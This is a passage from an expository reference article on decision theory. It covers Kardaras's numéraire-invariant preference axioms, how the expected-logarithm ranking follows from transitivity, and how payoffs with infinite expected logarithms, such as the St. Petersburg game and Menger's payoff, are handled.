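State-by-state dominance violates only A4. Under this relation, g is at least as good as f only if it pays at least as much in every state. If each state price is 0.5, the payoffs (2, 0) and (0, 2) each cost 1 and are affordable, but a payoff at least as good as both would have to pay at least 2 in each state, so it would cost at least 2 and be unaffordable.

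### Comparison with Savage

Savage's theorem also derives a single probability from preferences. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome of any kind to each state, such as a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his axioms require a complete and transitive ranking of all acts. They also include the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the preference between them cannot depend on what those outcomes are.

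Kardaras does not need to assume the sure-thing principle, because A1 implies it where the shared amounts are positive. But he considers only amounts of wealth and takes as given which events have probability zero. A person who regards one of the remaining states as impossible violates A2, because a loss in that state would not matter to them.

The two theorems also derive the probability differently. Savage defines one event as more likely than another if the person would rather stake a prize on it. This test often gives no answer under the relative-return relation. A person who assigns two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 ranks the payoffs (1.2, 1) above (1, 1.2), but does not rank (10, 1) against (1, 10), because each has a positive expected return in units of the other. Such bets reveal which state this person considers more likely only if the larger payoff is at most 1.5 times the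 smaller.

Savage must also turn comparisons of likelihood into numerical probabilities, so he assumes that events can be divided as finely as needed. Kardaras can calculate the probabilities from the share of spending on each state, even when there are only two states.

Savage's theorem also requires acts that yield the same outcome in every state, including absurd ones, such as an act that yields a miserable wet walk even in dry weather. Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that two such acts are enough for essentially the same result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. Acts that pay a fixed amount of money are less absurd, although an amount fixed in dollars varies in euros.

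Because Savage leaves the utility function open, a single purchase does not reveal a probability in his theory. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, study purchases at state prices by a person who maximizes expected utility with an unknown probability and an unknown concave utility function. If u is differentiable and g is the person's choice, then

pᵢu′(gᵢ) = λqᵢ

for every state i with a positive payoff, where λ is the same in all states. For the logarithm, u′(g) = 1/g, and pᵢ is the spending share. For other functions it is not. The table shows the probability of the first state that each utility function infers from the purchase of (1.2, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 0.5), along with what the person would then buy at prices (0.4, 0.6).

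| Utility | Probability of the first state | Purchase at prices (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.55 | (1.73, 0.51) |
| log x | 0.60 | (1.50, 0.67) |
| −1/x | 0.69 | (1.38, 0.75) |

A second purchase can therefore distinguish these three people. Echenique and Saito give an exact test of whether a set of purchases fits any probability with any concave utility function. With two states, one of its conditions is that if a person buys more wealth in the first state on one occasion and more in the second on another, the relative price of the first state must not have been higher on the first occasion. Kardaras's axioms are much more demanding, since they require identical spending shares on every occasion.

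### Whether the probability is a belief

Even if the spending shares never change, they may reflect something besides belief. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that the same choices fit any probability that gives every state positive weight, if the utility of money can vary with the state. Multiplying a state's probability by some number and dividing the utility in that state by the same number leaves every expected utility unchanged. The purchase of (1.2, 0.8) fits a person who considers the states equally likely but cares one and a half times as much about a proportional change in wealth in the first state, perhaps because they would have a child to support then.

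In one version of the problem, the inferred probability varies with the currency. Suppose a person considers two states equally likely and maximizes expected dollars. A euro will be worth 1 dollar in the first state and 2 dollars in the second. An analyst who assumes that the person's utility depends only on the number of euros will infer probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Numéraire invariance rules out this version, but not the case of the parent who needs money more in one state.

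Kardaras argues that the revealed probability P is the person's true belief Q if the person is risk-averse in the sense that they always find a payoff's mean under Q, received for certain, at least as good as the payoff itself. Consider a payoff of 1 if an event A occurs and 0 otherwise. Its mean under Q is Q(A), so the relative-return relation requires P(A)/Q(A) ≤ 1. No event can therefore be more probable under P than under Q. Since the probabilities of A and its complement add up to 1 under both, P and Q must be equal.

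This argument assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person in every state. The parent who gives the states equal probabilities prefers (1.2, 0.8) to receiving its mean, 1, for certain, and so isn't averse to risk in Kardaras's sense, even though they are buying a kind of insurance. Many decision theorists hold that choices can separate belief from need only if the person can influence which state occurs, a view that Baccelli disputes. Another way to separate them is to ask the person what they believe.

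### Convexity and best choices as demands of reason

A3 is hard to defend if a person must take each payoff whole. They may reasonably consider (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2) no better than a sure 1, but still want an equal mixture of the two, in which the risks cancel. With more than one state, anyone who satisfies all four axioms must leave some pairs unranked.

The axiom is more plausible if we read the relation as Kardaras does, so that a sure 1 is at least as good as f if someone holding the sure 1 gains nothing by moving wealth into f. If neither moving the first cent into f nor moving it into f′ brings a gain, it seems that splitting it between them should bring none either. This is true if the person values small changes by their expected value under a single probability.

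People who dislike unknown probabilities may violate A3. Suppose someone knows only that the first state has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each payoff by its lowest expected logarithm over this range. If they hold a sure 1, they would not move any wealth into (1.5, 0.6), whose mean could be as low as 0.96, or into (0.6, 1.5), for the same reason. But they would exchange the sure 1 for half of each, which pays 1.05 in both states. These choices violate A3, but they are a sensible way to deal with missing information. A person who already has a single probability has good reason to accept A3, so the axiom is a weak argument that everyone should have one.

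A4 rules out a different response to missing information. Suppose someone thinks the first state has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and considers g at least as good as f only if E[f/g] ≤ 1 under every probability in this range. This relation satisfies A1, A2 and A3. But if the price for each state is 0.5, the best choice is a sure 1 when the probability is 0.5 and (1.4, 0.6) when it is 0.7, so no payoff is best under the whole range. State-by-state dominance is the extreme case, in which the range includes every probability.

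This person still has to buy something, and might choose (1.2, 0.8) because nothing affordable is strictly better. An observer who assumed A4 would conclude that the person gave the first state a probability of exactly 0.6, although the person holds no such belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and incommensurable goods among the main challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences. Either can leave a person with several acceptable options and none that is at least as good as all the others.

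A4 requires a best choice in only one full budget set, but A1 extends this requirement to every full budget set, so the person needs a definite answer at all possible prices. This is reasonable for an investment rule that must always produce a portfolio that can be justified against each alternative. It is a much stronger condition on rational preference, because it requires people to have precise probabilities even for states about which they know almost nothing.

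## Adding transitivity: how the expected logarithm emerges

If two states are equally likely, Kardaras's four axioms do not rank the payoff (1.9, 0.4) against a sure 1. The payoff has a mean of 1.15, and the sure 1 has an expected value of about 1.51 in units of the payoff, so each has a positive expected return in units of the other. To rank such pairs, Kardaras looks for a transitive relation that keeps every strict preference from the relation those axioms define. The expected logarithm follows, although none of his conditions includes it.

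### The extension theorem

The new relation applies only to positive payoffs. It has to meet four conditions:

- **Numéraire invariance.** g is at least as good as f exactly when a sure 1 is at least as good as f/g.
- **Agreement.** If a sure 1 is strictly better than f under the relative-return relation, it is also strictly better under the new one.
- **Transitivity.** The new relation is transitive, unlike the first one.
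- **Weak continuity.** A sure 1 is at least as good as f in either of two cases: (a) it is at least as good as af for every a between 0 and 1, or (b) f never falls below some fixed positive amount, and the sure 1 is at least as good as f capped at n, for every n.

Kardaras proves that such a relation exists. Let P be the probability that the person's choices reveal. If the positive part of log(f/g) has a finite expected value under P, then every relation that meets the conditions ranks g at least as high as f exactly when

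E[log(f/g)] ≤ 0.

The relation therefore ranks payoffs with finite E|log f| by their expected logarithm, and it is complete on these payoffs. With finitely many states, every positive payoff meets this condition, so there is exactly one extension. Completeness is a conclusion here, whereas the theorem about weighted geometric means assumed that the person could compare every pair.

It is easy to check that the expected-log ranking meets the conditions. Agreement, for example, follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1. Showing that no other ranking meets them is harder.

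### Multiplying payoffs

Suppose that a sure 1 is at least as good as f and at least as good as g. Dividing the second comparison by g shows that 1/g is at least as good as a sure 1. By transitivity, 1/g is at least as good as f, and multiplying both by g shows that a sure 1 is at least as good as fg. So the product of two payoffs that are no better than a sure 1 is also no better than a sure 1.

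The relative-return relation lacks this property. The payoffs (1.9, 0.1) and (1.5, 0.5) both have a mean of 1, but their product, (2.85, 0.05), has a mean of 1.45. These are the ratios from the earlier intransitive triple. A numéraire-invariant relation is transitive if and only if it allows such products.

The next step uses a limit that has already appeared. As n grows, n(x^(1/n) − 1) falls towards log x, just as (x^a − 1)/a approached log x when power utility approached the logarithm. If f has an upper limit and E[log f] is below 0, then E[n(f^(1/n) − 1)] must also be below 0 once n is large enough. For that n,

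E[f^(1/n)] < 1.

The n-th root of f is then strictly worse than a sure 1 under the relative-return relation and, by the agreement condition, under the new relation too. Since f is the product of n copies of this root, f is no better than a sure 1.

The table shows the calculation for (1.9, 0.4).

| n | n-th root of the payoff | Mean of the root | n × (mean − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.900, 0.400) | 1.150 | 0.150 |
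| 2 | (1.378, 0.632) | 1.005 | 0.011 |
| 3 | (1.239, 0.737) | 0.988 | −0.037 |
| 10 | (1.066, 0.912) | 0.989 | −0.106 |
| 100 | (1.006, 0.991) | 0.999 | −0.134 |

The last column falls towards the expected logarithm, about −0.137. The mean first drops below 1 at the cube root, so three factors are enough. The cube root, r, is about (1.239, 0.737), and a sure 1 is strictly better than r. Multiplying both by r shows that r is strictly better than r², which is about (1.534, 0.543), and multiplying by r again shows that r² is strictly better than r³, which is (1.9, 0.4). By transitivity, the sure 1 is at least as good as (1.9, 0.4). It is strictly better, because if (1.9, 0.4) were as good as the sure 1, then by transitivity r would be too.

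### How long the chain has to be

No middle payoff can link (1.9, 0.4) to a sure 1 in a chain of two comparisons. Kardaras shows that if two payoffs are each no better than a sure 1 under the relative-return relation, their geometric mean, taken state by state, is also no better than a sure 1. A chain of two comparisons would make (1.9, 0.4) the product of two such payoffs, the middle payoff and the ratio of (1.9, 0.4) to it. The square root of (1.9, 0.4) would then be their geometric mean and have a mean of at most 1, but its mean is 1.005.

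The same reasoning works for chains of any length. A chain of n comparisons links f to a sure 1 exactly when E[f^(1/n)] ≤ 1, that is, when a person with power utility of exponent 1/n would consider the sure 1 at least as good as f. This person cares only about the mean when n = 1 and has square-root utility when n = 2. As n grows, their preferences approach those of someone with logarithmic utility.

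Payoffs whose geometric mean is barely below 1 need long chains. For (2, 0.49), whose geometric mean is about 0.99, the chain has 25 links. For (2, 1/2), whose geometric mean is exactly 1, no chain is long enough, because every root of the payoff has an arithmetic mean above 1.

### Ties and payoffs without an upper limit

Condition (a) settles ties like this one. If a is below 1, the payoff a · (2, 1/2) has a geometric mean of a, so a sure 1 is better. Since this holds for every such a, condition (a) makes the sure 1 at least as good as (2, 1/2). The same argument makes the sure 1 at least as good as (1/2, 2). Multiplying both by (2, 1/2) shows that (2, 1/2) is at least as good as the sure 1, so the person is indifferent between them.

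Without condition (a), a person could prefer one of two payoffs with the same expected logarithm. For example, they might rank payoffs by expected logarithm and break ties in favour of whichever pays more in the first state. With two states, this ranking meets all the other conditions.

Condition (b) matters only when there are infinitely many states. Suppose f pays e^(2^k − 4) with probability 3/4^k, for k = 1, 2, 3, … It pays about 0.14 three quarters of the time and about 55 just under 5% of the time, and the rarer amounts grow extremely fast. Its expected logarithm is −1, but every root of f has an infinite mean, so no chain connects it to a sure 1. If f is capped at any level n, the payoff is bounded and its expected logarithm is negative, so the argument about roots applies. Condition (b) then extends the conclusion from the capped payoffs to f.

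Some payoffs come arbitrarily close to zero, so condition (b) does not apply to them directly. Kardaras first adds to such a payoff an amount small enough to keep its expected logarithm negative. The enlarged payoff is no better than a sure 1, so the original, which is smaller, is worse than a sure 1.

These steps show that f is strictly worse than a sure 1 if its expected logarithm is negative, and equally good if the expected logarithm is zero. If it is positive, 1/f has a negative expected logarithm and is strictly worse than a sure 1, so f is strictly better. Dividing one payoff by another extends the result to every pair the theorem covers.

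### One toss, not many

The proof multiplies payoffs, as the growth argument does, but a single event determines all the factors. For r³, one coin toss determines all three, so the product can only be 1.9 or 0.4, with a mean of 1.15. In three rounds of Kelly's game, each factor would depend on a separate toss, and the product would have a mean of about 0.964.

The logarithm also comes from a different limit than in the growth argument, where the law of large numbers makes the average of many separate logarithms settle at its expected value. In this theorem, n is the number of small proportional changes into which one payoff is divided, and each such change is almost equal to the change in the logarithm. The theorem therefore applies even to a person who makes one choice and never invests again, and whose probabilities are only beliefs about a single event. For the same reason, it does not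 support the claim that a person should care about long-run growth.

### The axiom that the new ranking gives up

The new ranking keeps every strict preference of the first relation. On positive payoffs, it satisfies three of the four axioms behind that relation but violates A3, the one about mixtures, as the earlier comparison of the axioms showed.

Allowing products makes this loss of mixtures unavoidable. With more than one state, no relation can satisfy both axioms A1 to A4 and transitivity, because the axioms allow only relative-return relations and none of these is transitive.

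The meaning of the comparison also changes. Under the first relation, placing the sure 1 above (1.9, 0.4) would mean that its holder gains nothing by moving some of it into (1.9, 0.4). But the holder would move about 28% of it, which raises the geometric mean from 1 to about 1.02. The expected-log ranking instead compares holding only the sure 1 with holding only (1.9, 0.4), and it places the sure 1 higher.

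### Why require transitivity at all?

Kardaras calls transitivity "a more or less unquestionable requirement", but defends the first relation's lack of it, arguing that each comparison concerns a different set of mixtures. When he later adds transitivity, he gives no further argument for it.

In the theory of consumer choice, a person who buys g when they could also have afforded f reveals a preference for g over f. A person with Kardaras's preferences buys g when the state prices are pᵢ/gᵢ. At these prices, f costs E[f/g], as calculated earlier, so a budget of 1 is enough to buy f exactly when E[f/g] ≤ 1. The relative-return relation is thus a list of what the person would buy and what else they could have afforded.

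Such a list need not be transitive, because some payoffs are never affordable at the same prices. In the intransitive triple, the person buys (2/3, 2) at prices of 0.75 and 0.25, when they could have had a sure 1. At prices of 0.5 each, they buy the sure 1 when they could have had (1.9, 0.1). But (1.9, 0.1) costs 1.45 at the first prices, which the person could not afford, so they did not turn it down when they bought (2/3, 2).

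When a consumer's choices leave gaps of this kind, economists ask whether a transitive ranking could explain the purchases, rather than concluding that the preferences are intransitive. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the conditions under which one could. If the consumer has a single best choice from each budget, the condition is that the revealed preferences contain no cycle. Kardaras proves that the relative-return relation meets this condition.

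Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, likewise treat some intransitive relations as parts of an underlying transitive one. They cite Kotaro Suzumura's 1976 theorem that a relation has a complete and transitive extension that keeps its strict preferences exactly when no cycle contains a strict preference. There are usually many such extensions. Here, with finitely many states, chains of the first relation's comparisons already link any two payoffs with different expected logarithms, so the extensions can differ only in how they rank payoffs with equal expected logarithms.

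On this view, transitivity is a condition on the ranking behind the purchases, and the first relation's failure to be transitive is not a reason to reject that condition. Kardaras's point about mixtures is also no longer persuasive, because a ranking of whole payoffs does not depend on what a person could make by combining them.

The argument assumes that such a ranking exists. A person might know what to buy at any prices and still have no view on whether (1.9, 0.4), taken whole, is better than a sure 1. Kardaras finds the incomplete relation far more appealing because it does not force people to compare every pair. The extension matters only when the options are indivisible, since someone who can mix them makes the same best choice under either relation whenever expected logarithms are finite.

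### Can intransitive preferences lose money?

Philosophers usually argue for transitivity with the losing cycle of trades described earlier, which they call a money pump. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic version applies only to cycles of strict preference, so it does not establish transitivity in general. The relative-return relation has no cycles of strict preference.

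It can still lose money for a person who accepts any trade that is not for the worse. Suppose this person holds (0.7, 2).

1. They trade it for (1.8, 0.1), which the relation does not rank against it.
2. They trade (1.8, 0.1) for a sure 1, which is strictly better because the mean of (1.8, 0.1) is 0.95.
3. They trade the sure 1 for (0.686, 1.96), which is also strictly better.

They now hold their original payoff minus 2%. An investor who ranks payoffs by expected log avoids this loss by refusing the first trade, which would exchange (0.7, 2), with a geometric mean of about 1.18, for (1.8, 0.1), with a geometric mean of about 0.42.

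But a person can avoid the loss without a complete ranking. Someone who knows which offers are coming can see that the first trade may end in a 2% loss and cannot lead to anything they rank above (0.7, 2). In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that taking such a first step is irrational, even if each later choice would be permissible. He uses this rule in a separate argument that rational preferences must be complete. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational people may leave some pairs unranked. The pump therefore gives someone with the relative-return relation little reason to adopt transitivity unless they already accept completeness.

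In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody raises a more direct problem for transitivity. He argues that any plausible theory for people with incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it obeys the principle that one should not prefer an option to another that never does worse. This conflict does not arise for payoffs in money, because any two amounts can be compared and a payoff that never pays less than another never has a lower expected logarithm.

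### Which premise a critic should reject

Someone can prefer (1.9, 0.4) to a sure 1 and still have transitive preferences. Square-root utility gives a complete and transitive ranking, and it ranks the payoffs in the three-step chain as follows.

| Payoff | Expected square root | Expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.239, 0.737) | 0.986 | −0.046 |
| (1.534, 0.543) | 0.988 | −0.091 |
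| (1.9, 0.4) | 1.005 | −0.137 |

Anyone averse to risk prefers the sure 1 to (1.239, 0.737), because that payoff is uncertain and its mean is below 1. The person with square-root utility therefore agrees with this comparison, but disagrees with the next one, which comes from multiplying both payoffs by (1.239, 0.737). So they reject numéraire invariance, which is the more demanding of the two premises for anyone who wants to rank payoffs as a whole.

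## Payoffs whose expected logarithm is infinite or undefined

Every positive payoff has a finite expected logarithm when there are finitely many states, and the extension theorem ranks every pair. With infinitely many states, a payoff can grow so fast, or come so close to zero, that its expected logarithm is infinite or undefined. The theorem still ranks many of these payoffs but leaves some pairs unranked.

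### The St. Petersburg game and Menger's version

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the game pays 2^(k−1) if the first head comes on toss k. Each k has probability 2^−k and so adds ½ to the expected payoff, which is infinite. The expected logarithm is

½ · 0 + ¼ · log 2 + ⅛ · 2 log 2 + … = log 2.

A person who owns nothing else should therefore be indifferent between playing the game and receiving 2 for certain. By the same rule, the game is worth about 4.4 to someone who already owns 100 and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000.

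Risk aversion alone does not guarantee a finite value. Ziemba and MacLean give the example u(x) = x/log(x + A), with A above 2. This function is concave, but it grows almost as fast as x, and the game's expected utility is still infinite.

Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the expected logarithm can also be infinite if the payoffs grow fast enough. Let M be the payoff that gives e^(2^n) with probability 2^−n, for n = 1, 2, 3, … Its expected logarithm is ½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + …, which is infinite because every term is 1.

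| n | Probability | St. Petersburg payoff | Added to its expected logarithm | Menger's payoff | Added to its expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.17 | 55 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.17 | 2,981 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 0.13 | 8.9 million | 1 |

Payoffs of e^n do not grow fast enough, since their expected logarithm is only 2. But for any utility function u without an upper limit, choosing payoffs xₙ with u(xₙ) at least 2^n makes the expected utility infinite. A slower-growing function such as log(log x) gives M a finite value, but gives an infinite value to some games whose payoffs grow even faster.

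### Why utility without an upper limit conflicts with continuity

Suppose a payoff M has an infinite expected logarithm. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom requires some mixture of a sure 1 and M to be exactly as good as a sure 2. A mixture that gives M with probability p, and 1 otherwise, has an infinite expected logarithm for every positive p, so it is better than any sure amount. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of M, with 1 otherwise, ranks above a sure billion. At p = 0 the mixture is a sure 1, which is worse than a sure 2. No mixture is exactly as good as the sure 2, so the axiom is violated.

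The conflict can be shown using only finite expected logarithms. If M's payoff is capped, its expected logarithm is finite and grows without limit as the cap rises. The mixture with M never pays less than the same mixture with the capped game in its place. Anyone who ranks bounded payoffs by expected logarithm, prefers more to less and has transitive preferences must therefore give up this axiom or decline to rank M.

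*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes measuring such gambles with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. A half chance of a St. Petersburg gamble then has half the gamble's value, instead of the same infinite value. This allows finer comparisons, but the axiom still fails between values of different orders of infinity.

The geometric-mean theorem used another kind of continuity: if payoffs at least as good as g converge to f, then f is at least as good as g. Suppose that, for every n, one can divide the states into n equally likely events. For each event, take the payoff that gives ½ · 4^n if the event occurs and ½ otherwise. As n grows, these payoffs converge to a sure ½, so for large n continuity makes all of them worse than a sure 1. Under numéraire invariance and transitivity, their product must then also be worse than a sure 1. But exactly one of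 the n events occurs in every state, so the product is a sure (½)^n · 4^n = 2^n, which is better than a sure 1.

The argument adapts the proof in *Preferences over all random variables* (Assa and Zimper, 2017) that no complete ranking of all random variables is both continuous and convex, apart from trivial cases. It shows that the continuity assumption of the geometric-mean theorem is too strong for a rich set of states, even if each payoff takes only two values. The payoffs in the example all have expected logarithm log 2, so the expected-log ranking puts them above a sure 1, however close they come to ½. Kardaras's weaker continuity conditions allow this.

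### What bounded utility costs

A continuous utility function with upper and lower limits satisfies both kinds of continuity and gives every payoff a finite score. This idea is as old as logarithmic utility. In the letter that Bernoulli printed, Cramer suggested treating every amount above 2^24, about 17 million, as equal to 2^24, which makes the St. Petersburg game worth 13. (Ziemba and MacLean attribute the suggestion to Bernoulli.) Assa and Zimper use u(x) = x/(1 + x), which stays between 0 and 1. Under this function, M is as good as a certain payoff of 14.6.

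A utility function with finite limits at both zero and infinity cannot be numéraire invariant. Within expected utility, even invariance to a constant change of unit allows only power utility and the logarithm, and none of these has finite limits at both ends. For example, with u(x) = x/(1 + x), a payoff of 4 or 1 with equal probability has a certainty equivalent of 1.86, so a sure 2.25 is better. When all the amounts are divided by 100, the uncertain payoff has a certainty equivalent of 0.0248 and is better than a sure 0.0225.

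No other utility function avoids this problem while keeping numéraire invariance. The invariance requires an increase in a payoff from 1 to 2 in some state to count as much as an increase from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 8, and these equal increments of utility add up without limit.

Savage's theory rules out logarithmic utility. As *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) explains, it forces utility to be bounded because it requires a ranking of every act, including acts that pay like M. Assa and Zimper quote Wakker's view that this requirement is the main thing wrong with Savage's axioms. Dropping it makes it possible to keep the logarithm but leaves some payoffs unranked. This matters little to someone who only needs to compare investments, because nobody can offer M, whose fifth prize is already about 79 trillion.

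### What the ratio form can still compare

M and 2M both have an infinite expected logarithm, although 2M pays twice as much in every state. The ratio form ranks 2M above M, because log(2M/M) is log 2 in every state. It also ranks 2.25 · M against (4, 1) · M exactly as it ranks a sure 2.25 against (4, 1).

It also gives sensible investment advice. Suppose that an investor can buy any fraction of Menger's game at a price of 100 for the whole. If the investor puts a share b of wealth in the game and keeps the rest in cash, each unit of wealth becomes

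1 − b + bM/100.

The expected logarithm is infinite for every positive share b, so it cannot rank these shares. But for two different positive shares below 1, the ratio of the payoffs stays between fixed positive limits, so the expected logarithm of the ratio is finite. By this measure, the best share is about 30.5%. Choosing it over a share of 10% is as good as having 12% more wealth in every state. Ziemba and MacLean credit Cover and Thomas with using relative growth to resolve the paradox.

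Larsson and colleagues rely on the same advantage in statistics. They prove that there is always a bet against a hypothesis that is best in the sense of the ratio condition. Their proof uses utility functions with an upper limit, so the bet's expected logarithm need not be finite.

The theorem still gives a ranking if only the positive part or only the negative part of log(f/g) has infinite expectation. For example, M is better than every sure amount, and 1/M is worse. No utility function can represent all of these rankings. For each positive number t, let M^t be the payoff e^(t · 2^n) with probability 2^−n. Then 2M^t is better than M^t, and M^s is better than both whenever s is larger than t. The intervals from the utility of M^t to the utility of 2M^t, one for each t, therefore could not overlap. Each would contain a different fraction, but there are more positive numbers t than fractions.

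### When both sides are infinite

The payoff D pays M if another fair coin lands heads and 1/M if it lands tails. The positive and negative parts of log D both have infinite expected value, so E[log D] would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The extension theorem does not rank D against any sure amount, including 1.

Payoffs of this kind can also come from uncertainty about a statistical model. Assa and Zimper cite Martin Weitzman's observation that averaging a normal distribution over an unknown standard deviation gives a Student-t distribution, which has much heavier tails. If the logarithm of wealth has a Student-t distribution, every power utility other than the logarithm has an infinite expected value. The expected logarithm is finite if the distribution has more than one degree of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). At one degree of freedom, the positive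 and negative parts of the expected logarithm are both infinite, as they are for D.

Kardaras shows that a rule treating any payoff with infinite expected logarithmic losses as too dangerous, and so no better than a sure 1, contradicts itself. Suppose f has infinite expected logarithmic gains and losses. Then so does 1/f, and the rule ranks both no better than a sure 1. But if 1/f is no better than a sure 1, then f is at least as good as a sure 1, by numéraire invariance, so f ties with the sure 1. The same argument applies to 2f, which also has infinite expected logarithmic gains and losses. By transitivity, f and 2f tie, although 2f pays twice as much in every state.

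Kardaras suggests that one may leave such pairs unranked because the two payoffs are too risky relative to each other to compare. He also leaves open whether any complete ranking of all positive payoffs satisfies the conditions of his theorem.

### A complete ranking exists

The question appears to have no published answer, but the following argument, original to this reference, shows that the answer is yes. Two log-payoffs (logarithms of payoffs) are equivalent if their difference X is integrable, meaning that E|X| is finite. Each log-payoff then belongs to one class of equivalent log-payoffs, and one can add classes and multiply them by numbers.

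1. Place a class above zero if its members have gains with an infinite expected value and losses with a finite one. Sums and positive multiples of such classes are of the same kind, and a class and its negative never both qualify.
2. Extend this partial order as far as possible, keeping those properties. Zorn's lemma, a standard principle of set theory, guarantees that an extension exists to which one can add nothing more. It must place every nonzero class q above or below zero. If it did neither, one could add q, together with its positive multiples and their sums with classes already above zero. This would cause a contradiction only if −q were already above zero, and then q would be below it.
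3. Let g be at least as good as f if the class of log(g/f) is above zero, or if log(g/f) is integrable and its expected value is at least 0.

The resulting ranking is complete, and it meets each of Kardaras's conditions:

- **Numéraire invariance** holds because only the ratio g/f matters.
- **Transitivity** holds because classes above zero add up to classes above zero, adding an integrable amount does not change a class, and expected values add.
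- **Agreement.** If a sure 1 is strictly better than f under the relative-return relation, then E[f] ≤ 1 and f is not a sure 1. Since log x ≤ x − 1, the gains in log f have a finite expected value. If the losses do too, E[log f] is negative. If they do not, the class of log f is below zero. The sure 1 is strictly better in both cases.
- **Weak continuity, condition (a).** Multiplying f by a constant does not change the class of log f. If af is no better than a sure 1 for every a below 1, the class is either below zero or zero. If it is zero, E[log f] + log a ≤ 0 for every such a, so E[log f] ≤ 0.
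- **Weak continuity, condition (b).** If f stays above a positive amount, and f capped at n is never better than a sure 1, the expected logarithms of the capped payoffs are all at most 0. They converge to E[log f], which is therefore finite and at most 0.

Assa and Zimper also use Zorn's lemma to construct a complete ranking of all random variables, but they do not require it to place larger payoffs higher.

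This ranking must place D either above every sure amount or below every sure amount, but the argument does not determine which, so nobody could use the ranking to make a decision. The ranking then places 1/D at the opposite extreme, although D and 1/D have the same probability distribution.

This arbitrariness is a consequence of completeness, and not just of the construction. Let f₁ pay M² if a separate fair coin lands heads and e² if it lands tails, and let f₂ do the reverse. Both have the same distribution as M: each pays e² with probability ½, e⁴ with probability ¼, and so on. Suppose that payoffs with the same distribution always tie. Then f₁/M and f₂/M both tie with a sure 1, and so does their product. But in every state

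f₁f₂/M² = e²,

which is about 7.4. A complete ranking that meets the conditions must therefore sometimes prefer one payoff to another with exactly the same probabilities.

The order is also not constructive. For each n, let a coin toss decide in advance whether a payoff f takes the value e^(2^n) or e^(−2^n) with probability 2^−n. Changing finitely many signs in the exponents changes the log-payoff by an integrable amount, so it does not affect whether f ranks above a sure 1. By the zero-one law, the probability that f ranks above a sure 1 would therefore have to be 0 or 1. But reversing every sign turns f into 1/f, and exactly one of the two ranks above a sure 1, so the probability would have to be ½. The set of sign patterns that rank above a sure 1 therefore has no well-defined probability, and proving that such sets exist requires some form of the axiom of choice. Lauwers (2010), in *Purely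 finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, proves a similar result for measures that are additive over finitely many disjoint sets but have no nonzero part that is additive over countably many.

### Why a single number cannot replace the ranking

Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2026), in *Monotone Additive Statistics on Heavy-Tailed Convolution Semigroups*, consider rules that assign a real number φ to every probability distribution. They require that φ not fall when a distribution shifts towards larger amounts, and that φ for the sum of two independent risks equal the sum of their separate values. They prove that only φ = 0 meets both requirements. Applied to log-payoffs, this means that no useful score can cover every payoff distribution and add up whenever independent payoffs are multiplied.

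The proof first shows that φ must be zero for sure amounts. Suppose φ were positive for a sure 1. On distributions with a finite mean, φ can only be a multiple of the mean. If a risk is never negative and has an infinite mean, then capping it at higher and higher levels gives values of φ that grow without limit. The value of φ for the uncapped risk would have to be a real number at least as large as all of them, which is impossible.

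Adding a constant to a risk therefore leaves φ unchanged. Suppose that for every n some risk has a value of at least n. Shift each of these risks down until it is positive with probability at most 1/n, then replace its negative amounts with zero, which does not lower φ. A single distribution lies above all the resulting risks, so its value would have to exceed every n, which is impossible. Hence φ is bounded above and, by the same argument in reverse, bounded below. The sum of n independent copies of a risk has n times its value, so any nonzero value would violate one of these bounds for large enough n.

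Fritz and colleagues report that Ruzsa and Székely had already extended the mean to all distributions while keeping it additive. No such extension can also guarantee that larger amounts never lower its value.

The theorem does not contradict the complete ranking, which compares payoffs state by state. In that ranking, log M lies above every sure amount, as the proof requires. This is possible because the ranking does not express the value of a payoff as a real number.

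On a smaller collection of distributions, a useful score does exist. For a log-payoff X, Fritz and colleagues consider

σ(X) = ∫₀^∞ (P[X > x] − P[X < −x]) dx,

which cancels gains against losses of the same size before adding them up. Where this integral is well defined and finite, σ is monotone and additive over independent risks, and it equals the mean if there is one. It gives log D the value 0 and log(2D) the value log 2, so D ties with a sure 1 and 2D is better. For dependent risks, however, additivity can fail, and a transitive, numéraire-invariant ranking based on the score would need it for all the payoffs it ranks.

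## Other axioms that lead to the logarithm

Several theorems derive expected logarithmic utility without assuming numéraire invariance. Their conditions concern independent risks, infinite sequences of wealth, statistical evidence, or distances between probability distributions. Nearly all of them take the probabilities as given, whereas the theorems on numéraire invariance derive them. Power utility meets many of the same conditions, so a theorem's strongest assumption is usually the one that excludes power utility.

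### Adding up independent risks

Fritz and colleagues proved that no useful rule that assigns a number to every probability distribution can be both monotone (never lower for larger amounts) and additive over independent risks. Useful rules with both properties do exist for some smaller collections of distributions. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) study such rules for bounded random variables, with the added requirement that they assign a sure amount its own value. The median is monotone but not additive, and the variance is additive but can fall when the amounts rise.

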